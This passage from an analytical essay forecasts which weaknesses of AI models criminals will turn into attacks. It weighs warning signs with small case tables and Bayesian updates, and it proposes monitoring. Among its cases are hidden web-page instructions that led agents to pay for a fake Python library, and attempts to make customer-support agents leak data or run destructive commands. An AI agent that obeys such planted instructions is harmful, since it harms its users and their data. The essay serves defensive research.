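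AI could weaken attackers' work aversion by doing the work for them. According to lucavauda's *Failure got cheap*, Carlini and colleagues argued in May 2025 that if models make exploits much cheaper, attackers will find it worthwhile to target thousands of little-used programs that previously didn't repay the effort. In the model of Allodi and colleagues, an attacker whose costs fall to zero has no reason to wait. AI's help matters more for attacks that take skill, such as calculating adversarial examples, than for invented names, which already took little effort to exploit. The change seems small so far. net.wars' *The Sutton effect* describes research by Collier, Hughes and Thomas that found little early impact of AI-assisted programming on the cybercrime business.

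### Which warning signs separate the cases

The table counts six candidate warning signs in the three converted cases (including propaganda, where conversion is only probable), the two weaknesses unused for more than eight years, and the three unresolved cases.

| Candidate sign | Converted (of 3) | Long unused (of 2) | Unresolved (of 3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The error repeats reliably for some inputs | 3 | 2 | 3 |
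| An attacker can reach it cheaply | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| An existing trade can use it with its present skills | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| The systems have gained users or the power to act | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Amateurs already use it for small gains | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Researchers have published a demonstration | 3 | 2 | 2 |

Models repeat errors reliably in all the groups, so repetition can't be used to distinguish them. Unit 42 still uses it to rank invented domains, giving priority to those that a model keeps producing even at its least random setting. The domain in its 23-day case met that test, but the company doesn't report the number of failures for the test or for its watch list as a whole.

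A high success rate on ordinary inputs may even be more common among weaknesses that attackers haven't used than among those they have. Alexa misheard some words more than half the time, whereas the models tested by Khodayari and colleagues rarely followed the hidden instructions found on real web pages. An attacker who can put the same text in front of thousands of models doesn't need most of them to follow it.

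Published demonstrations are no better as a warning sign, because researchers demonstrated both of the long-unused weaknesses and often demonstrate a weakness in the same paper that warns about it. Growth in users and powers also appears in both groups of cases, since smart speakers and automatic filters spread widely too. That growth did matter for the thefts from agents. A narrower sign might therefore work better, such as whether a stranger can send text to a system that holds money or passwords, but nobody has counted how many such systems attackers left alone.

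Easy access is a slightly more informative sign. An attacker can easily hide text, publish false web pages or register unused names, while calculating an adversarial example usually requires some access to the model. The exception is Alexa, where an attacker needed only to publish a skill with the right name.

Amateur use is rare in both groups. Job applicants and academic authors were hiding instructions for small gains before the first reported scam. But the academics' attempts already count as manipulative use, so amateur use came before conversion only if conversion means fraud or theft. It also gave no warning in marketing and propaganda, where professionals seem to have come first.

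Only the existence of a trade suited to exploiting the error separates the groups completely. Search marketers had the customers and methods to influence chatbots, and propagandists already ran networks of websites. Scammers could borrow the technique of hiding text from search marketing. Mascellino describes two campaigns that used old tricks to bring AI agents to a page. In one, criminals combined manipulated search results with hidden instructions for agents to pay $3 for a fake Python library. The other used a misspelled address to imitate a cryptocurrency site.

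This result could easily be luck. If a sign appears at random in three of the five resolved cases, the chance that those are the three converted cases is one in ten. With six independent signs of that kind, the chance that at least one would separate the groups perfectly is 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 47%. Allodi and colleagues' theory predicts that criminals will prefer errors they can exploit without much new work, which is some reason to take this sign more seriously than the other five.

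The classification also depends on hindsight. Spammers had been trying to fool classifiers for decades, so a forecaster in 2016 could reasonably have said that an existing group of attackers was ready to use adversarial examples. We classify adversarial examples as "no" because spammers would have had to learn to calculate gradients, but it is easier to see that this was an obstacle after ten years in which they didn't learn.

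### One update, and how easily it moves

Suppose a forecaster thinks that attackers exploit 20% of publicly demonstrated model weaknesses within four years of the first warning. If people in an existing criminal trade could exploit a new weakness with the skills they already have, how far above 20% should the forecast for that weakness be?

Taken literally, the counts of 3 in 3 and 0 in 2 would make exploitation certain, which five cases can't justify. A common correction adds two imaginary cases to each group, one with the sign and one without. The chance of seeing the sign is then (3 + 1)/(3 + 2) = 0.80 for weaknesses that attackers use and (0 + 1)/(2 + 2) = 0.25 for the others. By Bayes' theorem, the new forecast is

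(0.80 × 0.20) / (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.25 × 0.80) = 0.44

The sign raises the forecast from 20% to 44%. The next table changes one classification at a time and keeps the 20% starting point. The likelihood ratio is the chance of the sign in the first group divided by its chance in the second.

| Classification | Likelihood ratio | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As above | 3.2 | 44% |
| Adversarial examples did have a suitable trade | 1.6 | 29% |
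| The propaganda case was not a conversion | 1.9 | 32% |
| Invented package names reach four years unused | 2.0 | 33% |
| Invented package names turn out to be converted | 3.3 | 45% |

Changing one case can remove more than half of the increase. Another conversion would hardly raise the forecast, because every known conversion already has the sign. A weakness that has a suitable trade and still goes unused would be the most informative new evidence. Invented package names could soon provide it, since they will reach four years in June 2027.

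A forecast depends as much on the starting probability as on the warning sign. Attackers are known to have exploited about 6% of ordinary software flaws. A forecaster who started from that rate would raise the estimate to 17% after seeing the sign, while one who started at 50% would raise it to 76%. The true share for model weaknesses is unknown because there is no list of the ones that nobody exploited or wrote about.

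Forecasts for individual names can use more data, but that data still contains few events. In Churilov's data, somebody registered 22 of 1,746 invented Python names (1.3%) and 3 of 536 invented npm names (0.6%). A Python name would therefore get a slightly higher forecast of being registered. But the only registration known to have carried malware was on npm, so the same adjustment could mislead someone forecasting attacks.

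### What the signs suggest now, and what to monitor

Invented packages, web addresses, repositories and agent skills all have a suitable trade, so the 44% forecast is a possible starting point for each, but it must fall as time passes without an attack. If exploitation is equally likely in every month of the four years, the chance of a first confirmed case before the deadline is now about 9% for packages, 34% for web addresses, and 42% for repositories and skills. If all these names count as a single failure mode, its four years end in June 2027, as they do for packages, and the chance is about 9% for the whole group.

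The low figure for packages counts only confirmed cases, which registries can't easily identify, so it doesn't show that the risk is low. Repeating Churilov's registry check every six months would help detect changes. If one malicious registration per half-year is the normal rate, three or more would occur by chance about 8% of the time and four or more about 2%, so a count of four would suggest a real change. Researchers would also need a comparison group of plausible names, which Churilov's study lacked. Registries could provide better evidence by recording how many failed requests a name received before someone registered it.

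Criminals already try to use hidden instructions, but how often they succeed is still an open question. Khodayari's search of the October 2025 web archive provides a baseline. Site operators had placed 80.6% of the instructions, contributors such as writers of job advertisements 17.6%, and commenters 1.8%. A rising share from outsiders would be more worrying than a rising total, because an attacker usually doesn't own the website that an agent trusts. The few attempts to steal data or run destructive commands were mostly aimed at customer-support agents, which may have access to customers' data. More attempts against these agents would suggest that attackers are looking for systems with data they can steal.

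Google plans to cover the hidden instructions it has observed on social media in a separate study, but those in private email will remain hard to measure. Companies that run agents could fill part of the gap by reporting attempted attacks as well as losses, and by stating what the agent was allowed to do.

Marketers and probably propagandists already try to steer chatbot answers, so forecasters should predict how much those answers will change. Researchers could ask the same products the same sample of ordinary questions every month and record how many answers rely on pages with false claims. The sample should include both popular and obscure topics.

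Adversarial examples and misheard skill names both lack the one sign that separated the groups, which supports a low forecast for both. For adversarial examples, the clearest warning sign would be criminals selling a tool that does the calculation for the buyer. Allodi and colleagues note that mass attackers usually take exploits from a shared pool rather than write their own. Among ordinary software flaws, inclusion in the Metasploit toolkit was one of the better simple predictors of attacks. Free research software alone would be a much weaker sign, because it has existed for years without starting a trade. Companies that run spam and malware filters could also examine a random sample of the files that got through, instead of only those with borderline scores.

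Someone would have to repeat the 2018 measurement to find out which errors voice assistants still make. App stores could then compare those errors with the names of skills they remove for bad behaviour. A few matches would mean little, but a cluster of malicious skills named after common mishearings would be hard to explain as coincidence.
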